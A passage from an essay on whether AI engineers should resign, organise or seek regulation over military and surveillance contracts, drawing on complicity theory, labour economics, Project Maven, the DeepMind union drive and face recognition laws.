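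That plainly covers someone who installs Google's Gemini model on a Pentagon network. Whether it covers someone who works on Google's Android phone software depends on how one describes the joint undertaking. She does not intend to help supply the Pentagon with AI, but she does intend to help run Google, which supplies it. The narrower description, supplying the Pentagon, is more plausible. If the joint undertaking were running Google, every cook in a Google cafeteria would share in every contract the company signs, and nobody with a conscience could work for a large organisation.

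In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. Roughly, they multiply how bad the wrong is by how responsible the contributor was for helping and by how much the help contributed to the wrong, then add something if the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Responsibility depends partly on what the person knew or should have known. By this measure, the Android engineer's complicity is close to zero because she helps the Pentagon only through Google's profits and reputation. A researcher who improves Gemini itself is more complicit, even if she was thinking of hospitals, because the Pentagon gets the improved model too.

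She could answer that she doesn't know what the Pentagon does with it. But Google agreed to "any lawful" use knowing that it would not hear about particular uses. Turner argues that agreeing not to know does not remove responsibility, and the phrase "should have known" supports him, at least for the executives who accepted the terms. That standard is harsher on a junior researcher who learned about the deal from the news.

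Lepora and Goodin also argue that complicity can be justified. They discuss the aid workers who fed refugees in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide, in camps that the killers controlled. The aid helped the killers, but without it the refugees would have gone hungry. So an engineer who is complicit in a bad contract doesn't necessarily have to quit. She can weigh her complicity against the good she does by staying.

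Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, extended responsibility to academic researchers. In a 2015 lecture, *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, he told his colleagues that their field was political because cryptography changes who can learn what about whom. Edward Snowden had revealed the extent of American mass surveillance two years earlier, and Rogaway thought academic cryptographers had done little to resist it. He argued that scientists should at least refrain from work that damages society and preferably choose work that helps. He advised his colleagues to think hard before taking military money and to build tools that make mass surveillance harder.

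This advice is easier for a tenured professor to follow than for George, and Rogaway did urge academics to use the freedom they have. But he also asked what the person who resigns will do instead, a question that arguments about resignation tend to skip. An engineer who leaves a surveillance project to work on encryption changes more than one who leaves it for an advertising company. By the same reasoning, quitting a job that protects people can do harm.

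### "If I don't, someone else will"

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined the excuse in the title on the assumption that only consequences matter, which is the assumption least favorable to refusal. He accepted that an act is not wrong if it truly makes no difference, but he thought people use the excuse too quickly.

One error is what he called a size illusion. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of class notes on the essay, explains it using the example of a famine. People see that a donation will not make a significant difference to the famine and wrongly conclude that it will not make a significant difference to anyone, when it may save somebody's life. Similarly, an engineer who cannot stop the military use of AI may still be able to keep one unreliable feature out of a targeting system.

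Another error is to dismiss one's share of a harm because it is tiny. Glover imagined 100 villagers, each with a lunch of 100 baked beans, and 100 bandits. If each bandit steals one plate, each has taken somebody's lunch. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager would notice the loss of any single bean, but all the lunches are still gone. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, which here comes to one lunch, and called this the principle of divisibility. The principle applies well to a language model that hundreds of researchers improve in small steps.

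The bandit example rebuts the claim that "my part is too small to count", but it doesn't apply to George, because somebody else would do all of his work if he refused. For cases like his, Glover looked to the side effects of a person's choice, which can include contributing to a spiral. For example, a party that is losing support looks like a wasted vote, so it loses more, and a single vote can affect that trend even when it cannot change the result. Recruiting may similarly become harder for a project that respected people are leaving. Glover also thought that acts of moral independence help to create "a climate where social pressures are less", in which the next objector finds it easier to speak.

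Williams doubted that George's refusal would have much of this effect, because it was not public enough to set a precedent and other people had probably already made up their minds about chemical weapons. This limits Glover's point without refuting it, because others have to know about a refusal if its value lies in its effect on them.

William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, turned the idea into career advice. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), he argued that the impact of taking a job is the difference between what you would do in it and what the next candidate would have done. On this view, people in lucrative but dubious careers add little harm, while the money they give to charity is mostly extra, since the next candidate would probably have kept it. MacAskill had become more cautious by 2017, when he and Benjamin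 Todd wrote for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that in the vast majority of cases people should not take a job that does serious direct harm, even if the benefits seem larger.

The caution is wise. Glover had already noticed that people would use bad versions of the no-difference argument to excuse terrible behaviour, and the temptation is stronger when accepting the argument lets them keep a well-paid job. The argument also tends to assume that each person who refuses leaves either a permanent gap or no gap at all. The effect is usually somewhere in between, and basic economics shows where.

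### How much labour one refusal removes

Suppose L people do a certain kind of work at the going wage. If the wage rises by one per cent, employers cut d per cent of the jobs and the number of willing workers grows by s per cent. Here d is the demand elasticity without its minus sign, and s is the supply elasticity.

Now one worker refuses to do this work at any wage. At the old wage employers are one person short, so they bid the wage up by a small fraction, x. At the higher wage they give up d × x × L jobs, and s × x × L new people come forward. The wage stops rising when the two together make up for the missing worker:

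d × x × L + s × x × L = 1, so x × L = 1 / (d + s)

Employment falls only by the jobs that employers give up:

d × x × L = d / (d + s) = |demand elasticity| / (|demand elasticity| + supply elasticity)

If d is 0.5 and s is 1.5, the fall is 0.5 / 2, or a quarter of a worker. New recruits supply the other three quarters. In a workforce of 1,000, the wage would rise by 0.05 per cent, too small a change to notice.

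The two elasticities are only illustrative, and a particular project's may be very different. A military programme with a fixed budget and a deadline may hire almost as many people even if wages change. If d is 0.1 and s is still 1.5, one refusal reduces the project's workforce by only a sixteenth of a worker. A large company can also move people from other teams, which makes the supply of labour to any single project very elastic. The formula leaves out the effect of the gaps this creates, which does some good if the replacements come from another weapons project and some harm if they come from a hospital project.

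The formula fails for scarce experts because it assumes that workers are interchangeable and that slightly higher pay will attract more of them. Few people can direct the training of a leading AI model, and a pay rise will not produce another one this year, so supply elasticity is close to zero over the life of a project. With s at 0.05 and d at 0.5, the formula gives a loss of about nine tenths of a worker. Even that is too low, because the formula leaves out the effect on colleagues' work. If twenty engineers are waiting for a design that only one colleague can produce, that colleague's departure idles all of them. A handful of such departures could stall the project, which is why Turner concentrated on a few people at Google who were very hard to replace.

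An employer can still respond to a refusal by offering an enormous bonus, hiring a competitor's expert, or building on another company's model. Scarce skills are needed mostly to create a model, while installing a finished one for a new customer takes more ordinary engineering. Top researchers who refuse therefore threaten the company's next model more than the contract they object to. Executives may fear losing that model more than losing any single contract, but its loss would also hurt hospitals that would use it.

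A company can be replaced too. After Google gave up Project Maven, other companies continued the work. The Next Web names Palantir as the successor, while *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) names Amazon and Microsoft. Google's contract was worth a few million dollars, and Palantir's investment in Maven has since grown to $13 billion.

### Quiet and public exits

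Others can learn something from a resignation, whatever its effect on the supply of labour. Signing a petition involves little sacrifice, so managers may reasonably wonder how much the signatories care. Giving up a well-paid job is stronger evidence of conviction. How much outsiders learn about the contract itself depends on who leaves. A lifelong pacifist would object to any military contract, so outsiders learn little about a particular one when that person resigns. They have more reason to examine a contract's terms when someone who supports defence work quits over them.

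They also need to know why the person left. Jeff Dean, for example, was a scarce expert whose refusal could have hurt Google. He had signed a pledge against autonomous weapons, and he left in August 2026. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* reports that he warmly thanked his colleagues in a farewell message. There is no public evidence that he left because of the Pentagon deal.

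According to Fortune's *Sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (2026), shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by around 5 per cent on news of the leadership changes. Demis Hassabis gave up the daily running of DeepMind in the same reshuffle, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to Jeff Dean. Investors apparently care who runs Google's AI research, but the drop put no pressure on Google over its Pentagon work because nothing linked the drop to that work. Executives who want to keep researchers like Dean have no reason to think that a different Pentagon contract would help.

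Leaving quietly protects friendships and future jobs, and a chief executive may listen better to a private explanation than to a public accusation. Some people who leave have also signed agreements that restrict what they may say. Still, employees who leave can usually speak more freely than those who stay. A former Google worker told the Internet Health Report (2022) that the last straw was the company's promise to avoid surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". The worker thought no such norms existed beyond whatever the United States and its closest intelligence allies wanted to do. The worker left partly to speak more freely, and joined the Stop Killer Robots coalition.

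### Four people who said why they left

Liz O'Sullivan worked at Clarifai, a New York company that was developing aerial photography and object detection for Project Maven. In January 2019, she wrote to the chief executive, Matt Zeiler, on behalf of a group of employees, asking whether the technology would go into weapons and requesting ethical commitments. According to Maldonado (2019), in *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out*, Zeiler told a meeting that Clarifai would probably provide technology for autonomous weapons, and O'Sullivan quit the next day. In her own essay, *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company’s Work* (2019), published by the ACLU, she says that she had asked Zeiler to sign a pledge against such weapons and that he announced he was "totally willing" to sell the technology to the government.

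O'Sullivan wrote for the ACLU that she "could not abide being part of that". She also said she would risk everything to get people talking about the issue, a remark that gave the Nobel Women's Initiative's *I was ready to risk it all* its title. She found an audience. She spoke at the United Nations, advised the campaign against autonomous weapons, and became the first technology director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, as The Markup recounts. But nobody has shown that Clarifai changed course. Zeiler maintained that the Maven work fitted the company's mission of speeding up human progress. Seven months after quitting, O'Sullivan told Maldonado that tech workers had a lot of power but "tech executives have more", and that legislation was the best way to get change.

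Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned on 7 March 2026, about a week after the company announced its Pentagon deal. She wrote that "AI has an important role in national security", but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons acting without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got" (The Next Web, 2026). In a later post she called the issue "a governance concern first and foremost". The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal* adds her complaint that OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined".

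Because Kalinowski accepted the aim and criticised the process, managers could not dismiss her as someone who would have opposed any deal. OpenAI replied by repeating its red lines and promising further discussion with employees and others. She cannot be credited with the changes OpenAI made to the contract, because her resignation at most added to pressure that was already working. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reported on 3 March, four days before she left, that the company was already seeking explicit prohibitions on domestic surveillance.

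René Mayrhofer, a professor of computer security, joined Google in 2017 as director of Android platform security. In *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell* (7 June 2026), he objects to the Pentagon agreement and to Google's retreat from its climate goals. He argues that the US government has repeatedly shown that its idea of a "lawful purpose" includes violations of international law. He is also angry about how Google made its decisions: "None of this is being debated or communicated within the company."

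Mayrhofer says he was never really involved with the cloud business, so on Lepora and Goodin's account he bore very little responsibility for the deal. His resignation makes more sense as a refusal to belong to an organisation whose leaders he no longer trusted. In his post he quoted the promises on weapons and surveillance that Google published in 2018, the year after he joined, and complained that times had changed. His departure took no labour from the Pentagon project. He had worked on protecting phone users, including through encrypted backups that even Google cannot easily read, which is the kind of work Rogaway was asking cryptographers to do more of. There is no sign that the resignation changed the contract. When Turner published his essay in July, the only other person he knew of who had left over the contract was Mayrhofer.

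Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently. Biddle reports that she began to doubt her role when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. In April 2026 she complained publicly while still employed. IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* quotes her as saying that the company had answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust leadership, "but it's all left very broad". The day after Google announced its classified Pentagon deal, she stopped working, using up sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October with an internal letter that urged her colleagues to "stay human".

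She gave both reasons for refusing. She could no longer stand working for a company that was going to help kill people, which is an objection to taking part. She also no longer believed that general-purpose AI would do more good than harm in the present world, and that belief connects her grid work to the military contracts more closely than it first appears. If the same general technology serves both, a peaceful project is part of the race to build it. Her resignation is too recent to judge by its results, and Google has not announced any change in response so far.

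### What the company loses when an objector leaves

However, the company may become worse if objectors resign. An objector who quits can no longer ask awkward questions at meetings, vote in an internal review or warn colleagues about a contract still in negotiation. If enough objectors leave, the remaining employees will be more comfortable with the work and will resist the next contract less.

How much a company's critics lose when an objector resigns depends on how much influence that person had there. Mayrhofer had little say over cloud contracts, so the internal opposition lost little besides a respected name when he left. Kalinowski's departure may be a greater loss. She led OpenAI's robotics work and wanted more deliberation about lethal autonomy, and she will not be there to demand it if the company ever considers putting its models into military robots. Turner had already spent months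 trying to be heard, and senior staff never assessed his detailed proposal, so he gave up very little influence over that deal by leaving.

An employee who declines a task but keeps the job stops contributing directly and can still argue against the project from inside the company. But the company can usually give the work to someone else on its staff, so the refusal may have almost no effect on the project. This option is also open only to people whose task can be separated from what they object to. A DeepMind researcher who refused to improve Gemini for the Pentagon, for example, would have to stop improving it for everyone.

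Timing probably matters more than any of this. Mayrhofer, Kalinowski and Liguori all left after their company had signed, when the most executives could do was amend the deal or behave differently next time. A credible threat to leave beforehand would have made executives consider both the objection and the prospect of losing the employee while the terms were still open. Such a threat requires someone whose departure would hurt the company and who is prepared to go. O'Sullivan did not have that kind of power over Clarifai, but she did the next best thing by making her reason for leaving unmistakable to Zeiler and her colleagues. She put her question in writing, waited for the answer, and left as soon as she had it.

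For most engineers, then, the case for resigning has to rest mainly on not taking part in the work, though a resignation may also send a public signal. That is enough to justify resigning, but it gives little reason to expect the contract to change. Google's retreat from Project Maven in 2018 is the best example of resignations followed by a reversal. Nolan recounts that several employees quit while the company was still defending the contract. But some 4,000 of their colleagues had signed a petition against it, and nobody can say how much the resignations added.

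## The case for acting together

A company can usually replace one engineer who refuses a task, and can dismiss that engineer without much trouble. Both get harder when many people refuse at once. The first replacements are the people most willing to do the work. After that, the company has to search further and pay more for each one, and in a specialised field it may run out of candidates. If it dismisses forty people, it also loses their knowledge, and news of the dismissals puts off applicants.

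Joint action spreads information too. Engineers who privately object to a contract often see their colleagues working normally and assume that everyone else approves. A petition with 500 names corrects that mistake. Organisers can also pool facts, since one team may know what the customer asked for while another knows what the software can do.

### Four refusals out of ten

Suppose a surveillance project has ten engineers whom the company cannot replace in time, and needs seven of them to finish. The project fails if four refuse to work on it. Ana, one of the ten, can change the outcome only if exactly three of the other nine refuse. If fewer refuse, the project continues whatever she does, and if more refuse, it fails even if she keeps working.

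Let each of the other nine refuse with probability 0.3, independently of the rest. There are 84 ways to pick three people out of nine, so the probability that exactly three refuse and six do not is:

84 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.27

Ana therefore has more than a one in four chance of deciding whether the system gets built, which is a lot for one employee. But if the company can find three replacements, it takes seven refusals to stop the project, and her chance drops to about one in 50. If the company can replace everybody, her chance is zero.

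Ana's chance of being decisive also falls as the workforce grows. If a project has 1,000 engineers and needs 700 of them, 301 refusals stop it. Her chance is highest when each engineer refuses with a probability of about 0.3, because the expected number of refusals is then almost exactly at the threshold, but even then it is just under 3 per cent. If each refuses with probability 0.2, it is less than one in a billion.

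People who refuse separately also often risk their jobs without stopping the project. In the team of ten, if each person has a 0.3 probability of refusing, four or more refuse only about 35 per cent of the time. About 62 per cent of the time, between one and three people refuse and the project goes ahead anyway. They can avoid this by talking first. If Ana and three colleagues each promise to refuse on condition that the other three do, nobody risks anything until there are enough of them. This only works if they trust each other, because the company can offer any one of them a bonus to back out, as Alex Turner feared Google would do. Seeing colleagues refuse may also encourage others to do the same. If this raises everyone's probability to 0.5, the chance of at least four refusals rises from 35 to 83 per cent.

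### Olson's free riders

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson explained why people who share an aim often fail to pursue it. If a campaign succeeds, everyone who wanted the result gets it, including those who did nothing. Each person therefore has a reason to let others take the risks, and if enough people reason this way, the campaign never happens. Olson thought this free-rider problem was worst in large groups, where one contribution hardly changes the result. He argued that such groups generally have to compel people to contribute or give contributors something that others do not get, such as the legal help a union offers its members.

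A protest against surveillance is in one respect harder to organise than a campaign for higher pay, because it mainly benefits strangers and the engineers gain nothing material if they win. But Olson's reasoning applies to people who care only about the result. Someone who refuses because she does not want to take part in a wrong gets part of what she wants even if the project continues. People like her can be the first to join, when joining is most dangerous and least likely to matter. Organisers can then make it easy for others to follow, for instance by asking only for a signature.

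### Polaroid and Lucas Aerospace

Two employees began one of the earliest campaigns of this kind. In October 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist at Polaroid in Massachusetts, and Ken Williams, a photographer there, found a sample identity card for a South African government department. The apartheid government made black South Africans carry passbooks that controlled where they could live and work, and Polaroid's instant cameras could produce the passbook photographs in minutes. With a few colleagues, Hunter and Williams formed the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers' Movement. They demanded that the company leave South Africa, condemn apartheid publicly and give its South African profits to liberation movements, and they called for a worldwide boycott.

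In January 1971 Polaroid promised to stop selling to the South African government. It continued to sell to the public there through a local distributor, which was to improve its black workers' pay. The next month Polaroid dismissed Hunter; Williams had already left. In 1977 a leak revealed that the distributor had secretly kept supplying the government, and Polaroid ended its business in the country. The workers got their main demand after seven years, with help from a boycott and the leak. But a company can easily retaliate against a movement that small, and Polaroid had got rid of the two people who started the campaign long before then.

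At Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer with a large military business, the workers were much better organised. When the company was planning job cuts, a joint committee of shop stewards (elected union representatives) from its 17 sites asked workers what else they could make with the skills and machines they had. In January 1976 the committee published a plan of about 1,200 pages, which proposed some 150 products, including heat pumps, kidney dialysis machines, wind turbines and hybrid engines. With it, the workers could answer the common objection that opposing arms contracts would put them out of work.

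The Lucas unions had an accepted right to bargain over pay and jobs, but management refused to negotiate over the plan because it considered the choice of products its own business. The government did not force it to negotiate. The workers built some prototypes, and the campaign may have delayed some redundancies. In 1981 the company dismissed Mike Cooley, an engineer who had helped lead the effort. Other firms later built large industries on several of the plan's ideas, so it did not fail for technical reasons.

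### Project Maven

Google signed its Project Maven contract in September 2017 and tried to keep it quiet. *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement* (Tarnoff) reports that employees who found out initially raised their concerns through official channels, without success. In February 2018 they began circulating an open letter asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (quoted in Eaves 2018, *Tech workers revolt*). More than 3,000 people had signed by April, and about 4,000 eventually did. The organisers also compiled research on the project, asked pointed questions at company meetings and spread memes on Google's internal forums. Several employees resigned (press reports at the time said about a dozen). In early June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

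The employees got less than they had asked for. Google let the existing contract run out instead of cancelling it. The AI principles it published the same month contained the pledge on weapons and surveillance, but Pichai said the company would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Still, in October Google dropped out of the bidding for the Pentagon cloud contract that Microsoft was also seeking, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with the principles.

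They won this much even though fewer than one in twenty of Google's roughly 85,000 employees signed the letter and they never organised a strike. Tarnoff, who writes as a supporter of the movement, argues that they did not need one. Google's engineers were expensive to hire and train and could easily find other jobs, so executives feared that low morale would hurt recruitment and retention. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) similarly attributes the movement's early successes to a shared culture and to high demand for a small supply of AI specialists. Stopping a project this way may take far fewer people than halting the work by striking. Employees only have to cause more trouble than executives think the project is worth, and Maven was a small contract for Google.

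University researchers won a similar dispute faster. In April 2018, fifty of them announced they would not collaborate with any part of KAIST, a South Korean technology university, because they suspected a centre it ran with the arms maker Hanwha Systems would work on autonomous weapons. KAIST soon stated it would not develop such weapons. Like Ana's team, the researchers were few and hard to replace, and KAIST could satisfy them without giving up much.

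The Maven victory encouraged employees at other companies. Within a month, workers at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce had written open letters against contracts with immigration agencies, and the Amazon letter also opposed selling face recognition to the police. These campaigns had no comparable early success. In 2020, Belfield still counted the immigration contracts among the unsettled disputes, and most later campaigns against military work have failed to stop the contracts. The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and Computer Weekly cites reports that it has used the system for targeting in the Iran war.

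### Dragonfly and "ethics whack-a-mole"

In August 2018, two months after the Maven decision, Google's employees learned from the press that the company had been secretly building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. A prototype reportedly linked searches to the user's phone number, which would also have made it a surveillance tool. About 1,400 employees signed a letter that month asking for a role in ethics reviews and enough information to judge what they were working on. In November hundreds signed another letter demanding that Google halt the project. In July 2019 a Google executive told a US Senate committee that the company had terminated it.

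The employees deserve some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. Human rights groups and members of Congress had also criticized Dragonfly, and Google's privacy staff had reportedly objected to how the team was using data.

Two of the organisers already worried about what would happen after they won. In an email quoted by Belfield, they circulated the August letter and wrote, "Individual employees organizing against the latest dubious project cannot be our only safeguard". They called this approach "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

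Employees can campaign against a project only after someone discovers it, and both Maven and Dragonfly were well under way by then. Classified contracts may never come to light. Organisers must also persuade their colleagues again for each new project, while the company pays sales staff to find the next customer. Stopping one project does not bind the company in future unless employees also win a general rule.

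### Google's AI principles, 2018 to 2025

The AI principles were meant to be such a rule, but they did not stop Google from signing Project Nimbus with the Israeli government in 2021. In February 2025, after six years and eight months, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer names any use it will refuse.

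ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, an article by an unnamed DeepMind employee, says that Google made the change without input from DeepMind's safety and responsibility team. Several hundred employees signed a petition against it, which the company ignored. Less than fifteen months later, Google agreed to the Pentagon's "any lawful" terms. More than 600 employees signed another letter, which also failed.

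Google kept its promise for nearly seven years, a fairly long time given that it could withdraw it whenever it liked. But the 2018 campaign could protect the promise only as long as executives feared another campaign like it. By 2025 the people who had won the promise had no standing organisation, and the new petition drew perhaps a tenth as many signatures as the Maven letter.

### The argument for a permanent organisation

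This history is the best argument for a union or another lasting organization. Such an organization keeps its members, money and contacts between disputes, so the next campaign does not start from nothing. It can give legal help to people who risk their jobs, which makes free riding less attractive. It can also turn a company's promise into an agreement that the company may not change on its own.

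Redwine and Tan (2026) accept that union recognition and contracts can help protect workers and sustain an organisation for the long term. But in *The Perils of Delayed Conflict*, an excerpt from a book based partly on their experience as organisers in the industry, they warn against what they call the Recognition Playbook, in which workers win legal recognition, then negotiate a contract, and put off other fights until they have one. American unions usually start collecting dues only once a contract is in force, so they have a financial reason to avoid risky confrontations before then. The contract typically lasts three or four years and bans strikes during that time.

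Winning union recognition at a large technology company could take years, and organisers tell employees with urgent complaints that they will have to wait. Redwine and Tan admit they ran a campaign at Twitter this way even though they knew Elon Musk was about to take over. They would rather workers start with small fights, which teach them to act together, and seek recognition only when it adds to their leverage. They argue that recognition hinders workers who already have enough leverage.

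Redwine and Tan's point about delay fits military contracts well, because a company can negotiate and sign one within weeks. They are less convincing about the danger of doing without a union contract. The Maven organisers did roughly what they recommend, and the only written commitment they won was a policy that Google later deleted.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In early May 2026, about a week after Google's Pentagon deal became public, staff at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They were the first staff at a major AI laboratory to ask for union recognition. According to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed the request, but the staff as a whole had not voted.

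The organisers want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the pledge it deleted in 2025. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal* also lists stronger whistleblower protection, and the employee who wrote for ZNetwork mentions assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

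Google rejected the request on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. If such talks fail, unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee for compulsory recognition, which a law that took effect in April had made easier (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the Communication Workers Union predicted a formal ballot within months. The ballot had still not taken place on 1 December, when Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that the roughly 1,200 London staff would vote soon. The union needs more votes for than against, and its supporters hope that over half the office will take part. Meanwhile, another union, Prospect, has won permission to recruit at Google's British offices under a new right of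 access (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

Winning the ballot would not by itself give the staff a say over the Pentagon contract. The British government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1* describes a right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. A notice about one such case, *Method Agreed*, adds "any other matters agreed by the parties", so Google would have to consent before the staff could bargain over a right to refuse work. DeepMind already argues that the staff may negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts they work on. Lucas Aerospace's managers took much the same position fifty years ago.

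The union would therefore need some other way to make Google agree. Its campaign includes what it calls research strikes, in which employees stop work on core products such as Gemini. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that leverage had always meant "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". Steinhorn's interviewees, all union supporters, think the London researchers can do this because they are scarce and the company worries about losing them. Hassabis once said, in a remark Belfield quotes, that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there were too few of them.

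A right to refuse would be worth having even though the company could reassign the work, because more people would refuse if it were safer. Ana's example shows how quickly that improves the odds in a small team. But the right would do little for people who work on Gemini itself, since they have no separate military task to decline. The proposed ethics body could matter more for them, provided that it reviewed contracts before Google signed them and could block them.

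The drive has already coincided with one smaller gain. When Sofia Liguori, who had taken part in it, resigned in October, she published DeepMind's employment terms for researchers, which forbid them for life from expressing negative opinions of the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking at amending the clause in existing contracts. That change would result from one former employee's publicity rather than from collective bargaining, but it would let future objectors warn their colleagues and the public more freely.

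## The case for regulation

Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance by editing a web page. If Congress had put the same limits into law, removing them would have taken a vote in both chambers and the president's signature. The limits would also have applied to Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir.

Supporters of regulation point to that difference. A successful petition at Google restrains only Google, as Project Maven showed. A law applies to every supplier, and its penalties make an abandoned contract less attractive to the next bidder. It also stays in force after sympathetic executives and the engineers who campaigned for it have left. Legislators also answer to voters, who include the people under surveillance, whereas Google's engineers and executives are unelected. Microsoft's president, Smith, made this last point publicly in *Facial recognition technology* in July 2018, arguing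 that elected governments should make the rules for companies rather than the other way round.

Face recognition is the best test of the argument for regulation, because companies, cities and states all tried to restrain it within a few years of each other.

### Microsoft asks for a law

In 2018 police in Oregon and in Orlando, Florida, were using Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software. The Atlantic Council reported that year that employees, investors and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had protested. Microsoft sold a competing product, and that December it asked governments to start passing laws in 2019. Its paper *Facial recognition* warned of "a commercial race to the bottom" in which firms had to choose between social responsibility and market success, because a company that turned away dangerous customers would lose them to one that did not. A legal minimum would let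 firms compete without having to make that choice.

Under Microsoft's proposal, suppliers of face recognition software would have to explain its limits in plain terms and let independent testers check it for errors and bias. A trained person would have to review a match before anyone used it for a decision that could seriously affect somebody. Police could use the software to follow a particular person through public places only with a court order, or in an emergency that threatened death or serious injury. Microsoft argued that people's faces deserve the same protection as their phones. It based this last rule on *Carpenter v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision from that June, which requires police to get a warrant before they obtain a phone company's records of where a phone has been.

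Microsoft was asking for rules it could easily accept. Its list banned no use outright and let shops treat customers as consenting if they walked in past a notice. Washington, Microsoft's home state, passed a law in 2020 that followed much of the list. The law's sponsor, the state senator Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft, and the ACLU opposed it as too weak. Still, the law generally requires a warrant for continuous tracking. It also applies to public agencies whichever company's software they buy, which Microsoft could not have achieved through its own terms of sale.

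### City bans and company pauses

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to forbid its police and other departments to use face recognition. Oakland, Boston and others followed. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

The companies acted after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. On 8 June IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, to give Congress time to legislate. On 11 June Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to American police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

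Congress has not passed such a law. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and in 2024 Microsoft forbade American police to use its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. Both restrictions are limited in scope. In 2024 the Justice Department's public list of AI projects included an FBI project that used Amazon's Rekognition. In 2023 IBM agreed to build a biometric system for the British Home Office that would include face matching, which IBM distinguished from mass surveillance.

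The pauses changed who supplied the police more than they changed what the police could do. Clearview AI, a small company that had copied billions of photographs from websites and social media, kept selling, and within two years it claimed that about 3,100 American law enforcement agencies were using its product. This was the race Microsoft had described, and the most cautious companies had left it.

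Most of the early city bans on police use of facial recognition are still in force, and they apply whichever company supplies the technology. But police can easily get around them, and some did not last. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked police in neighbouring places to run searches for them. New Orleans banned most police use in 2020, then relaxed the ban in 2022 amid a rise in violent crime. Virginia replaced its near-ban with conditional permission in about a year. City bans also don't bind federal agents. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave its officers a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a face photographed in the street with government databases.

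So the record supports the claim that law binds more firmly than company policy, but only within the territory and agencies it covers. There is less support for the claim that laws last, since voters who fear crime can undo a ban through the same democratic process that produced it.

### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about a gap in American privacy law. *Carpenter* dealt with location records that the police had compelled a phone company to hand over. But weather, shopping and game apps can also record where a phone goes, and their makers can sell those records to data brokers, which trade in personal information. Government lawyers reason that an agency needs no warrant to buy data that any advertiser could buy, because the purchase is not a search. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it was buying phone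 location data on this basis.

A broker's file usually identifies phones rather than people, but a phone that is at one address at night and another during working hours can often be traced to a single person. An analyst can do this by hand for a few suspects, while an AI system can do it for every phone in the file, add purchases, vehicle records and social media posts, and then list everyone who attended both a certain mosque and a certain demonstration. Each step may be legal, but legal experts told Nolan that the result amounts in practice to mass surveillance.

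The most direct remedy is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill that would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a narrower remedy that would apply only to the Pentagon. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), known as HALO, would bar the department from using AI to buy Americans' personal data from brokers. It would also bar the department from using AI to track anyone's location in the United States without a warrant or other specific legal authority. The same restrictions would apply to any resulting analysis the Pentagon shared with another agency, so sharing it would not be a way around them. However,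 the FBI and the immigration agencies could still buy data and analyse it themselves.

HALO also has a drafting problem that could undo much of this. A later section exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the surveillance rules. A language model that sorts location records is not a weapon system, so if it counts as semi-autonomous, the rules would not apply to it, even though they were plainly written to cover such software. Schiff very likely did not intend this, but a government lawyer looking for a lawful way to get the data would quickly find the exemption.

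### The defence bill of 2026

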